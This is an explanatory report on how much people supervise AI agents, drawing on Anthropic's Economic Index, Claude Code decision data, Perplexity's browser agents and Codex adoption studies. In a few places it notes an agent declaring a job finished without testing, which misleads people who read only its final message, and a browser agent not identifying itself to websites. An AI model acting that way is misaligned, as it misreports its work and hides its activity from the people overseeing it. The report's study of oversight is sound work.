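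People were less involved in more complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

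The most independent agents mostly did low-risk work. A model scored each action for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Automated checks that a computer system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests. Rare uses could be missing because the method discards small groups.

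Roughly 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic did not report how many of these had a person involved. If the share was the same as for calls overall, at least 2,200 would have had no one involved. The true number could be lower if businesses guard irreversible actions more carefully, or higher if they prefer to automate routine emails.

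## Whether people delegate tasks or work through them with the AI

Approval settings determine which actions a person checks in advance, but not how much of the work that person does. Someone who approves every command may still have handed the whole job to the agent. The Anthropic Economic Index is the longest record of how people and AI divide work. Since its first report in February 2025, it has sorted conversations with Claude by how people collaborate with Claude.

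### Five ways of working with Claude

A model assigns each sampled conversation to one of five patterns, or to none if it doesn't fit. Anthropic counts two of the patterns as automation and three as augmentation.

| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Asks Claude to translate a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and comments on the result as needed | Asks for an edited email, then for a more casual version | Automation |
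| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Drafts a grant application with Claude, rewriting each paragraph in turn | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how a mortgage works | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Asks Claude to find mistakes in a finished essay | Augmentation |

The first two examples come from Anthropic, and the others are illustrative.

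Some exchanges are hard to classify as either automation or augmentation. If the person with the email had also rewritten a few sentences between the two requests, the exchange could be classified as task iteration, which counts as augmentation. "Edit" and "revise" were among the words most typical of task iteration in Anthropic's November 2025 data. Augmentation also covers exchanges that involve little or no shared work, such as asking for last night's football score, which counts as "learning".

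Automation in this sense is different from autonomy. In Anthropic's example, a person asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, which hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide. The request also carries little risk of harm, because translating text in a chat window changes nothing on anyone's computer. A high share of automation can therefore occur with very little unsupervised agent activity.

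### Automation rose in 2025 and then fell back

Anthropic publishes figures for its chat product Claude.ai and, since September 2025, separate figures for API traffic, which comes mostly from businesses.

| Report | Data from | Claude.ai: augmentation / automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | January 2025 | 57% / 43% | – |
| March 2025 | March 2025 | little change | – |
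| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% / 49% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% / 45% | about 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | slightly more augmentation | sharply less automation |

The August figures for Claude.ai are derived from the changes Anthropic reported in January 2026, a rise of five percentage points in augmentation and a fall of four in automation. The API figure for August comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025).

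Anthropic originally reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation, which add up to 100%. Its later charts put the same data at 56% and 41%, with the remaining conversations fitting no pattern. Measured consistently, automation on Claude.ai rose from 41% to 49%, then fell to 45%.

The directive share changed more than the total automation share. It rose from 27% of conversations in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Subtracting it from the automation share leaves about 14%, 10% and 13% for feedback loops in those months. So between January and August, people handed over more tasks and gave less feedback on them, and by November both changes had partly reversed.

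Anthropic concluded in January 2026 that the underlying trend was still toward automation, but that the August figure had overstated how fast it was moving. A four-point change over ten months is weak evidence of a trend, especially since the next report showed a slight shift in the opposite direction.

### Why the chat figures don't show a steady shift

One reason is that coding has been moving from chat to the API. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, while their share of API traffic grew. Anthropic reports that Claude Code accounted for a large share of its sampled API traffic by February 2026.

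The move of coding from chat to Claude Code is a poor explanation for the fall in chat automation from August to November, though it matters a lot for Claude use as a whole. Its effect on the chat figures depends on which conversations leave. Suppose 49 of 100 chats are automated. If seven of the automated ones move to Claude Code, 42 of the remaining 93 are automated, or 45%, which matches the fall without anyone changing how they work. If the seven are joint coding sessions instead, the automated share rises to 53%. Anthropic describes the coding that moved as mostly augmentative, which suggests the second case. It also found that the November shift toward augmentation occurred across many occupations, not only programming.

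Anthropic suggested that new features had made chat more collaborative. In the months before the November sample, Claude.ai added file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and reusable instructions called Skills. The explanation is plausible, since a person who receives an editable file has more reason to ask for changes, but Anthropic did not test it.

The mix of users also changed between November and February. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. More casual users signed up, and simple questions about things like sports results and the weather became more common. Such questions probably count as learning, one of the two patterns behind February's slight rise in augmentation, so part of that rise may have come from people looking things up.

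People who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to make directive requests and more likely to iterate on their work. An influx of new users should therefore raise the directive share, even if each person becomes more collaborative with experience. The published totals do not separate these effects.

Each of these reports sampled only about a week of conversations, from November 13 to 20 for the January 2026 report and from February 5 to 12 for the March report. With a million conversations, random sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the changes are real differences between those weeks, but a single week can be unusual. Students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample, which explains part of the fall in coursework. The US tax deadline is a more extreme example. On April 14, 2026, tax-related conversations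 were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic has sampled continuously since its June 2026 report, which should remove this problem from later comparisons.

### Overall use can become more automated while chat becomes less

The share of all Claude use that is automated depends on the mix of products as well as on what happens within each:

**total automation = chat automation × chat's share of use + API automation × API's share of use**

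Suppose the API made up 20% of use in August 2025 and 40% in November. These shares are invented, but the automation rates are published.

| | Chat automation | API automation | API's share of use | Total automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 49% | 77% | 20% | 54.6% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 75% | 40% | 57.0% |

The automation rate falls in both products but rises overall because use shifts toward the more automated one. With these rates, the API's share of use would have to grow from 20% to just over 32% for the overall rate to rise.

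The index does not show each product's share of total traffic, because Anthropic samples a million records from each product regardless of its traffic. The units also differ, since a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation and an API record is a single request and its reply.

The February data weaken the case that the total kept moving toward automation. If API automation had dropped to 60% and chat automation to 44%, for example, the API would need to account for more than 81% of use to keep the total at 57%. The API's share could have grown that much, given how quickly Claude Code spread, but the index can't confirm it.

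API traffic became less automated even as more of it came from a coding agent. Anthropic describes a sharp fall in automation but only a slight rise in augmentation. Since the shares add up to 100%, requests that fit no pattern must have become more common. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and a call that only reads a file and picks the next step may look like neither delegation nor collaboration. Claude Code also often runs with a person at the keyboard, unlike a program that sorts incoming email all day. The fall may therefore be due more to how the classifier labels fragments of agent work than to people delegating less.

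The API figures are also biased toward automation, because a classifier given only one request and one reply can miss the discussion around them and may mistake a long joint effort for a series of orders. Although API traffic was more automated than chat, other measures suggest that the delegation was often narrow. In November 2025, the average API task would have taken a person 1.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours on Claude.ai, and people gave Claude less freedom to make decisions through the API than in chat.

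Claude rated its own work as successful in 49% of API records, compared with 67% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic suggests that chat has the higher rate because users can clarify and correct. But a single API call from the middle of a job may look unfinished even when the whole job succeeds, so the gap is weak evidence that delegating produces worse results.

Two small categories of API work at least doubled their share of traffic between November and February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was trading, where programs had Claude monitor markets and propose specific investments. Both deserve attention despite their size because a shift toward automation could directly add to risk. If nobody reviews an email or a trade before it goes out, a mistake can mislead a customer or cost money.

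### Autonomy in chat and in Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 report puts more weight on how much Claude decides for itself. A classifier rates each conversation's autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Scores are lowest for calculations, translations and simple questions, where the request largely determines the answer, and highest for websites, games and presentations, which involve many choices that the user did not specify.

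The report compares Claude Code with a combined group of chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and the gap for scripts and short pieces of code was 0.53. Because Cowork is also an agent, the gap between Claude Code and chat alone may be larger.

Such a gap may arise because people delegate more when they make the same kind of thing in Claude Code, or because they use Claude Code for things that leave more to decide. A simplified example with two kinds of output shows how to separate the two explanations.

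| | Translations | Apps | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% of use, score 2.0 | 50% of use, score 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code | 45% of use, score 2.2 | 55% of use, score 4.2 | 3.3 |

In this invented example, Claude Code's average would be 3.2 if it had the same mix of output as chat. So 0.2 of the 0.3-point gap comes from people delegating more of the same work, and the other 0.1 comes from building more apps. This matches the split Anthropic found in its real data, where about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks.

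The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. Some Claude Code users may have edited the draft by hand afterwards, which the session would not record. Even so, Claude chose the draft's structure, examples and tone in one go, with no feedback from the user along the way.

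The model explains only part of the difference. Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models in general use, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a cheaper model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably explains more of the difference than the model does.

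That conclusion is reasonable, but the apparent effect of the product includes differences between the people who choose each one. Someone who wants to hand over a blog post may choose Claude Code for that reason, while someone who wants to think it through may prefer chat. If chat users moved to Claude Code, their blog posts might still take several rounds. Separating the effects of the product and its users would require randomly assigning people to products.

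The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. It is about 9% of the scale's range, but this can't be compared directly with the difference between 13 rounds and one, because the scores and the number of rounds measure different things. A person can go back and forth over every word of a translation, and a single prompt can specify a website in detail. Averaging the scores also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The scale is useful for comparing products and types of work, but its scores can't be converted into a number of actions or agent-hours.

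### Who delegates more

The June report also linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions. People with a larger share of automated sessions said AI could already do more of their work. Delegating may have taught them what Claude can do, or they may have delegated because they already believed AI could do the work. They were also more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and reported learning as much from AI as other people did. These answers are self-assessments, so heavy delegators could still be losing skills without noticing.

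Women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation, and women spent more active time in chat. Only 12% of the sample were women, which suggests that people who use Claude often enough to be included are far from typical of the workforce. If new users are more like the general population, chat could become more collaborative even if current users delegate as much as they do now.

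On Claude.ai, people who have used the product longer make fewer directive requests, whereas in Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without approval more often. One possible explanation is that people learn to keep chat for problems they want to think through and send the rest to an agent. The published data don't follow the same people across the two products, so this remains a guess.

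### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

A directive request can still leave most of the important choices to the user. To find out who makes them, Anthropic used the interactive Claude Code sessions from its study of expertise, which came from about 235,000 people. A model lists the meaningful decisions in each session, classifies each as planning or execution, and attributes it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

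| Kind of decision | Made by the person | Made by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | about 70% | about 30% |
| Execution | about 20% | about 80% |

These are averages across sessions. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a person who made the average share of each would make seven planning decisions and eight execution decisions, or 15 of the 50 in total. The agent can therefore make most of the decisions even when a person seems to be directing the work.

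Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. This fits the finding that users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests. But decisions about how to do a task can be the dangerous ones. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space has made the plan, and the agent decides which files to delete. Claude makes about four in five decisions in the category that includes choosing commands.

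Claude makes 30% of the planning decisions, which is still more than a tool normally makes. These include deciding when a job is finished, and an agent that stops too early or declares success without testing can mislead a person who reads only its final message.

Some decisions are hard to attribute to either the user or Claude. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one, both have contributed, but the method assigns the decision to one of them. The transcript also leaves out choices the user made before the session, for example in a meeting. These problems could push the shares in either direction, so the 70% and 20% figures are better evidence that planning and execution differ than of the exact share for each.

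According to a footnote in the study, the average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code counts the time the tool was actively running, not people's hands-on time. The figure is therefore closer to active agent-hours than to hours of human work, and people may be doing something else for much of that time.

The study leaves out scripted jobs, in which a person makes the planning decisions once, when writing the script, and the agent may make the execution decisions thousands of times. Including those jobs would probably lower the human share of decisions considerably.

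Evidence from OpenAI suggests that scientists divide their work in a similar way. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. Scientists often asked the AI to propose a research direction when they were looking for one, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

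Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. Scientists may have checked other output themselves, for example by working through a calculation on paper or running the code in the lab. Within the same task, they followed up this way more often when a request needed greater expertise. This is encouraging for oversight, since people seem to pay more attention where mistakes are harder to spot. Agents on Anthropic's API showed the opposite pattern, with less human involvement in complex tasks. ChatGPT conversations are shorter and easier to follow than long agent jobs, which may explain the difference.

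### Research work inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also measured how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. The company rates the work on six levels, an approach that goes back to Ho's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_. O*NET is a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and Ho proposed a similar one for tracking the automation of AI research.

*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a summary for Korean developers, reports the results for August 2026. The shares for level 3 and for the levels below it can be calculated from the published totals.

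| Level | Role of Claude | Share of AI research and development work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Works fully autonomously | 0% |
| 4 | Leads the work | 26% |
| 3 | Collaborates with people | more than 64% |
| 0–2 | Plays a smaller role | less than 10% |

The table mainly describes joint work. Claude collaborated on nearly two thirds of the work without leading it, and people still supervised the 26% that it led, which is the figure that attracted the most attention. Under the Economic Index's definitions, most of this research would probably count as augmentation, even though the company's agents run for far more hours than its employees work.

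Anthropic put the share of work that Claude led at under 1% in February, so it grew at least 26-fold in six months. Some of that growth may come from sorting Claude's role into levels. If Claude was close to leading many kinds of work in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The share can therefore jump while the underlying change is gradual, and it can stall if the remaining work is much harder to hand over.

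*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only between 0% and 20% of it. A year later, a model rated Claude as leading about a quarter of the research and development work. The two results are only roughly comparable, because a person may lead a task without doing most of it, and staff who say they can't fully delegate a task may still let Claude lead it while they check the result. Both show heavy use of AI but little complete handover.

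### How far the classifiers can be trusted

Almost every number in the Economic Index depends on Claude's interpretation of how people use it, and a model may be biased in its own favour. This bias would distort the results more when Claude judges its own contribution, such as whether it succeeded or led a research project, than when it identifies whether a person sent corrections, which mainly requires reading the transcript.

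It is also unclear which answer would suit Anthropic, since high autonomy makes its product look capable but high human involvement makes it look safe. The company published both the August 2025 rise in automation and the later fall, which is some evidence that it does not select results to fit one story.

A more practical problem is that the classifier itself changed. Anthropic used its Sonnet 4 model to label the August 2025 conversations and Sonnet 4.5 for those from November. It had found that different models can label the same data differently, though usually only by a modest amount. The measured share depends on two kinds of error:

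**measured automation = automated conversations labelled correctly + other conversations labelled automated by mistake**

Suppose 45% of conversations are automated in both months, and both models label those correctly. If the older model mislabels 12% of the other conversations as automation and the newer one mislabels only 5%, the measured share falls from 51.6% to 47.8%. That is about the size of the reported drop, even though only the classifier changed. Most of the November rise in augmentation came from task iteration, the pattern easiest to confuse with feedback loops. Having both models label the same sample would show how much of the reversal was real.

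Anthropic added several measures in January 2026, including autonomy, and checked the classifiers' labels against human ratings on a small set of Claude.ai conversations. Users had given staff permission to read these conversations by sending feedback. For API traffic, the researchers used internal and synthetic data. They revised or dropped classifiers that performed badly, and found that a simple question sometimes worked better than a detailed one. Anthropic is confident that the measures point in the right direction but warns against treating any of them as exact.

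Those checks may miss some problems. People who send feedback are probably more pleased or more annoyed than most users, and synthetic conversations may be tidier than real ones. A classifier could do well on both and still misclassify a confusing six-hour session.

For Claude Code, Anthropic also compared labels with the software's automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is good evidence that the classifier can identify the kind of work in a session. It is much weaker evidence for the 70% and 20% shares of decisions, because no automatic record shows who came up with a plan. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Two models can also agree because they make the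 same mistake. Anthropic points out that the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

Outsiders are even less able to check the research scale. According to 박정환, verifying it would require a shared method across companies, and either independent evaluators or another company's model to test the model that does the rating. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the broader point that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

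Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk teams have, and to have them monitor measures like this one. That would be an improvement, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a limit of the arrangement. METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't examine most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

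The classifiers for Claude Code are easier to test without access to private data, because Anthropic has published their full instructions and the sessions in *SWE-chat* are public. Researchers could have models from several companies label those sessions, and experienced programmers could review the ones on which the models disagree. This would show whether Claude attributes the same decisions to people and to itself as other models and human experts do. It would not produce new estimates for the whole product, because the developers in *SWE-chat* are not typical of all users.

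## Agents that operate browsers and computers, and agents outside software work

Coding agents mostly work through commands and files, but a lot of office and personal work happens on websites and in programs that people operate by hand. Computer-use agents can do this work because they control a browser or a whole desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Much of the usage data on these agents comes from Perplexity, an AI search company.

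### How an agent operates a screen

If someone asks an agent to change the delivery address on an online order, the harness takes a screenshot of the shop's website and sends it to the model. The model replies with an action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top, where the "Orders" button is. The harness performs the click and sends the model a new screenshot. The cycle repeats, perhaps a dozen times, until a screenshot shows that the shop has saved the new address.

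Some browser agents read the page as text, with or without an image of it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browser agents, explains that the harness gives each element of the page an identifier, which the model uses to refer to that element in its reply, as in "click [1582]".

If the shop offers an API, an agent could update the order with a single call containing the order number and the new address, and the shop's software would return a confirmation or an error. An agent working from screenshots has to judge from the next image whether its click worked, and a pop-up or a slow page can mislead it.

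Operating a computer through its screen can take many actions. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, agents used more than 150 steps on about four in five of the tasks that a skilled person finishes in under half an hour. By comparison, a typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions. The test deliberately uses long tasks, so everyday requests probably take fewer steps.

Tasks that were quick for people were often hard for the agents. Of the tasks that took people under 30 minutes, 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, partly because the agents had trouble reading and using the screen. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do in a browser.

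### What a person can see and approve

A screen agent is easy to watch because it shows familiar pages instead of shell commands, but approving its actions one by one works badly. A request to approve "click at 640, 410" means little without the page, and the same kind of click can open a menu or place an order. By contrast, a request to approve an API call that changes an order's address can show the exact order and the new address beforehand.

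One solution is for agents to ask for approval only before important steps. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of released agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser continues by itself once started, and has the index's highest autonomy rating. Asking before important steps works only if the agent recognises them, which can be difficult when a button labelled "Continue" also submits a payment.

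The sandbox that protects a programmer's computer is also less useful here, because an agent logged in to someone's email can send a message to the wrong person without touching a file on the machine.

Websites may not be able to tell how much of their traffic comes from these agents. The index reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. If an agent uses a customer's browser and account without identifying itself, the shop may record its activity as the customer's. The companies that make the agents are then the main source of usage data.

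### Who used Perplexity's browser agent

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet from its launch on July 9, 2025 to October 22. The study used data on millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries, and classified the agent queries of a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent. A query counted as an agent query only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar; searching the web did not count.

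People in digital technology jobs made up 28% of the agent's users, and students made up 12%. A classifier inferred most users' occupations from their queries, so these shares are approximate. Richer countries had many more agent users per million people.

| Topic | Share of agent queries |
|---|---|
| Productivity, such as documents, email and account settings | 36% |
| Learning and research | 21% |
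| Media and entertainment | 16% |
| Shopping | 10% |

Personal use accounted for 55% of queries, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. The sample left out business accounts, so professional use probably made up a larger share of the agent's overall use. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%.

Some of these tasks, such as purchases, messages and account changes, can have immediate consequences. Account management made up 7% of queries and was spread over many websites. Its top five sites accounted for only 28% of those queries, compared with 97% for music and videos. A few large video sites could agree on rules with the makers of agents, but this would be much harder for the thousands of sites where people have accounts.

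The average person in the first group to get access made nine times as many agent queries during the study as the average person in the last group, but the first group had access for up to 106 days and the last for only 21. Per day of access, the first group's average could be less than twice the last group's.

These figures describe an early product. Perplexity began replacing the agent the day after the study period ended, and the new version can work across several browser tabs.

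### The same request to a search tool and an agent

In February 2026 Perplexity released Computer, a more general agent that can browse, write code, create documents and pass work to other agents. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares it with Perplexity Search, which answers questions with cited sources. The researchers sampled 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person opened with almost exactly the same request in each product. The pairs came from 8,357 users between February 27 and May 27, and included only Computer sessions in which the agent did more than look things up.

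| Per session | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Median running time | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Messages from the user | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Sessions that paused for the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the user stopped at least once | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Comparing the same requests from the same people removes many of the usual differences between groups of users. But users may have sent a request to Computer because the answer from Search was inadequate, which would make the sample over-represent tasks that suit an agent.

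Computer ran for an average of about five minutes per message, close to the 4.3 minutes per turn in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions. Long autonomous runs therefore also happen outside programming, at least among people who choose a product built for such runs.

The logs don't show how many of these sessions ran with nobody watching. Computer asked for approval at least once in 24.2% of sessions, and 62% of sessions never paused for the user. Some users were probably watching the sessions that never paused, while others may have walked away from sessions that later paused.

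The researchers take the similar stop rates as a sign that users largely trust Computer to finish. But a 26-minute Computer session gives users far more time to stop it than a 33-second Search session. Per minute of running time, users stopped Computer about 43 times less often than Search. They may trust it, or they may have been doing something else. Assuming one stop per stopped session, users also interrupted Computer less often than Claude Code, after about 0.7% of their messages compared with 5% to 9% of turns.

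### How much time the agent saves

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* also estimates that Computer cut the average time per task from 269 minutes to 36. The 36 minutes are the agent's 26 minutes of running time plus an assumed 10 minutes for a person to write the request and review the result.

The 269 minutes are an estimate of how long someone using only Search would take. The researchers counted Computer's actions and assigned each a human time: 15 minutes to write a file, 10 to edit one, five for a command or a call to an outside service, and half a minute for a click. This method makes an inefficient agent appear to save more time. If it edits a file six times to fix its own mistakes, it adds an hour to the estimated human time.

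A second estimate avoids this problem. A model that read only the users' requests estimated the average human time at 227 minutes. The researchers also calculate that Computer would still save time even if the minutes assigned to each action were seven times too high. Computer therefore probably saves a lot of time when its output is usable, but 269 minutes is not a reliable measure of how much.

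It is less clear how often the output was usable. The researchers judged quality by what users did next, and found clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of messages to Computer and 2.9% of messages to Search. This measure would miss mistakes that users didn't notice. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity, which benefits if its paid agent looks better than its free product.

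Tool calls are also hard to compare across products because some do much more work than others. The researchers assigned minutes to each action and assumed that one call to an outside service does as much work as ten clicks. An agent that clicks through websites will therefore seem much more active than one that does the same work through APIs.

### Work outside people's own fields

People used Computer for more demanding work than they used Search for. In a sample of 10,000 requests from 5,000 people who used both, half of the Computer requests were to create something new, compared with 26% of the Search requests. About 51% of the Computer requests needed real knowledge of at least three fields, compared with 17% of the Search requests.

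The study also reports that 59% of Computer requests fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search requests. At least part of this gap comes from how the researchers defined occupation. They used the field of most of a person's searches, which guarantees that Search requests will match it fairly well. For example, an accountant with a second job in marketing who searched more about marketing would count as a marketer, and any accounting work they sent to Computer would count as outside their field.

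If the rest of the gap is real, it matters for oversight, because people who have an agent draft a contract or marketing plan they couldn't write themselves are also less able to spot its mistakes. In Claude Code, people who knew little about a task reached verified success about half as often as those with more expertise.

### Non-developers in Codex and Cowork

Johnston and colleagues measured how fast Codex was spreading beyond programmers by labelling people as developers or non-developers according to what they mostly asked for. The non-developer group covered both office work and personal projects. From August 1, 2025 to June 2026, the number of active non-developers grew roughly 140-fold on individual accounts and 190-fold in organizations.

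These multiples are so large mainly because few non-developers used Codex in August 2025, when it was still a specialist tool. Suppose the number of non-developers had grown 140-fold from 1,000, and the number of developers 20-fold from 100,000. Codex would have gained 139,000 non-developers and 1.9 million developers. These counts are hypothetical, but they show that the faster-growing group can add far fewer people. A small starting group also makes the multiple imprecise, because a 3% sample of 1,000 people contains only about 30.

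The method probably also exaggerates the growth. Johnston and colleagues labelled people by their requests in the 30 days before June 11, 2026, so anyone who had stopped using Codex by then appears to have no label and to be missing from the counts for earlier months. If half of the non-developers who used Codex in August 2025 had since stopped, 70-fold growth would appear as 140-fold.

Perplexity's growth figure for Computer also needs care because it is a running total. After 90 days, Computer had received 84 times as many requests as in its first week. With no growth, the total would have been about 13 times the first week's number, so the average week had about 6.5 times as many requests as the first, which is still fast growth.

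OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams moved most of their AI use to Codex within a few months. The median legal employee generated 13 times as many tokens per month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. The amount of legal work did not necessarily grow 13-fold, because agents write many tokens that never reach the finished document. Legal staff at other companies had barely started to make the switch.

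Office workers use Codex partly for technical work. Sales, marketing and recruiting staff in outside organizations often used it to produce documents and similar material, but engineering operations was the largest category of use overall.

Anthropic's Economic Index can't show how many people use Cowork, the company's comparable agent, or how long it runs, because Anthropic combines Cowork data with data from ordinary chat.

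### What agents on Anthropic's API do

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API in late 2025 and early 2026. The rest included business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail, none of which accounted for more than a few percent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is an overstatement, since about half of the calls were for other work.

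The share of jobs outside software was probably even larger, because a sample of calls over-represents long jobs such as coding. If a coding job takes 40 calls and a customer service job takes five, an even split of calls between the two means only one job in nine is coding. Counting jobs is a better way than counting calls to judge how widely businesses use agents.

On Perplexity's Computer, software and IT made up 13.8% of requests, followed by finance at 10.8% and marketing and sales at 7.6%. The software and IT share is lower than on Anthropic's API partly because it is measured in requests instead of tool calls, and partly because Perplexity sells Computer for general office work.

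Some of the other agents in the API sample sent meeting reminders or watched an inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages. They scored high for autonomy (about 7.5 out of 10) and low for risk (1.7). Agents trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Agents that moved reactive chemicals in laboratories scored higher for risk (4.8) but only 2.9 for autonomy, meaning they mostly followed explicit instructions.

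These sources all come from American companies. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers published for agents, notes that there is little evidence about usage on Chinese platforms and that it is unclear which environments agents can access.

### Business agents with few steps and close supervision

The agents that businesses build for themselves look much more limited. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot, between April and November 2025. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and in 47%, fewer than five.

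Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent helps medical staff get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, then reviewing whether the treatment is necessary, then identifying risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the stages. Another agent investigates faults in live computer systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked inside a sandbox with automated checks.

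A ten-step limit is less restrictive than it sounds, because Claude Code averages about ten actions per prompt and half of the turns in Zhu and colleagues' sessions had two tool calls or fewer. The main difference is that a coding agent can continue for hundreds of actions when a job needs it, while many business agents have to stop.

The 68% is also a share of systems, so the other 32% could account for most of the steps. The step figures come from only 60 responses, many from people connected to the researchers' networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

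A survey of more than 500 technical leaders, described in Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), seems to give a different picture. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* says that 57% used agents for work with several stages and 16% for processes that crossed teams or business functions. Both sets of results can be true, because an agent can work in several stages, as the insurance agent does, without working alone. Anthropic also sells AI models, so it has a reason to emphasise the more ambitious uses.

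Models have improved a lot since Pan and colleagues finished collecting data, so businesses may have relaxed these limits. Anthropic's more recent *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often came from reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026) highlights Anthropic's warning that managers who push AI can make workers feel watched.

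The interviews suggest that a company has to redesign jobs, not just adopt a better model, to change how it works. They are a poor basis for estimating how many companies let agents work alone, because all 58 participants are customers of one AI company, and those who agreed to an interview may be unusually keen on AI.

### Whether other fields will follow coding

Programmers can check much of an agent's work easily by running tests, and can usually undo a bad change. Pan and colleagues describe coding as rare in this respect. In insurance, an AI agent's mistake may go unnoticed until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late.

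The framework in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* helps show why this matters. An agent takes longer than a chatbot to instruct and review, but saves time on each step:

**break-even number of steps = extra time to instruct and review the agent / time saved per step**

The study's estimates imply that the agent saves about 2.2 minutes per step. If it needs 10 extra minutes of instruction and review, it saves time on any task with more than about five steps. This assumes that review takes the same time however many steps there are, which is reasonable if one test run can check the whole result. If a lawyer had to spend 1.7 minutes checking each step, the saving would shrink to half a minute per step, and a task would need 20 steps to break even. If checking took more than 2.2 minutes per step, the agent would never save time.

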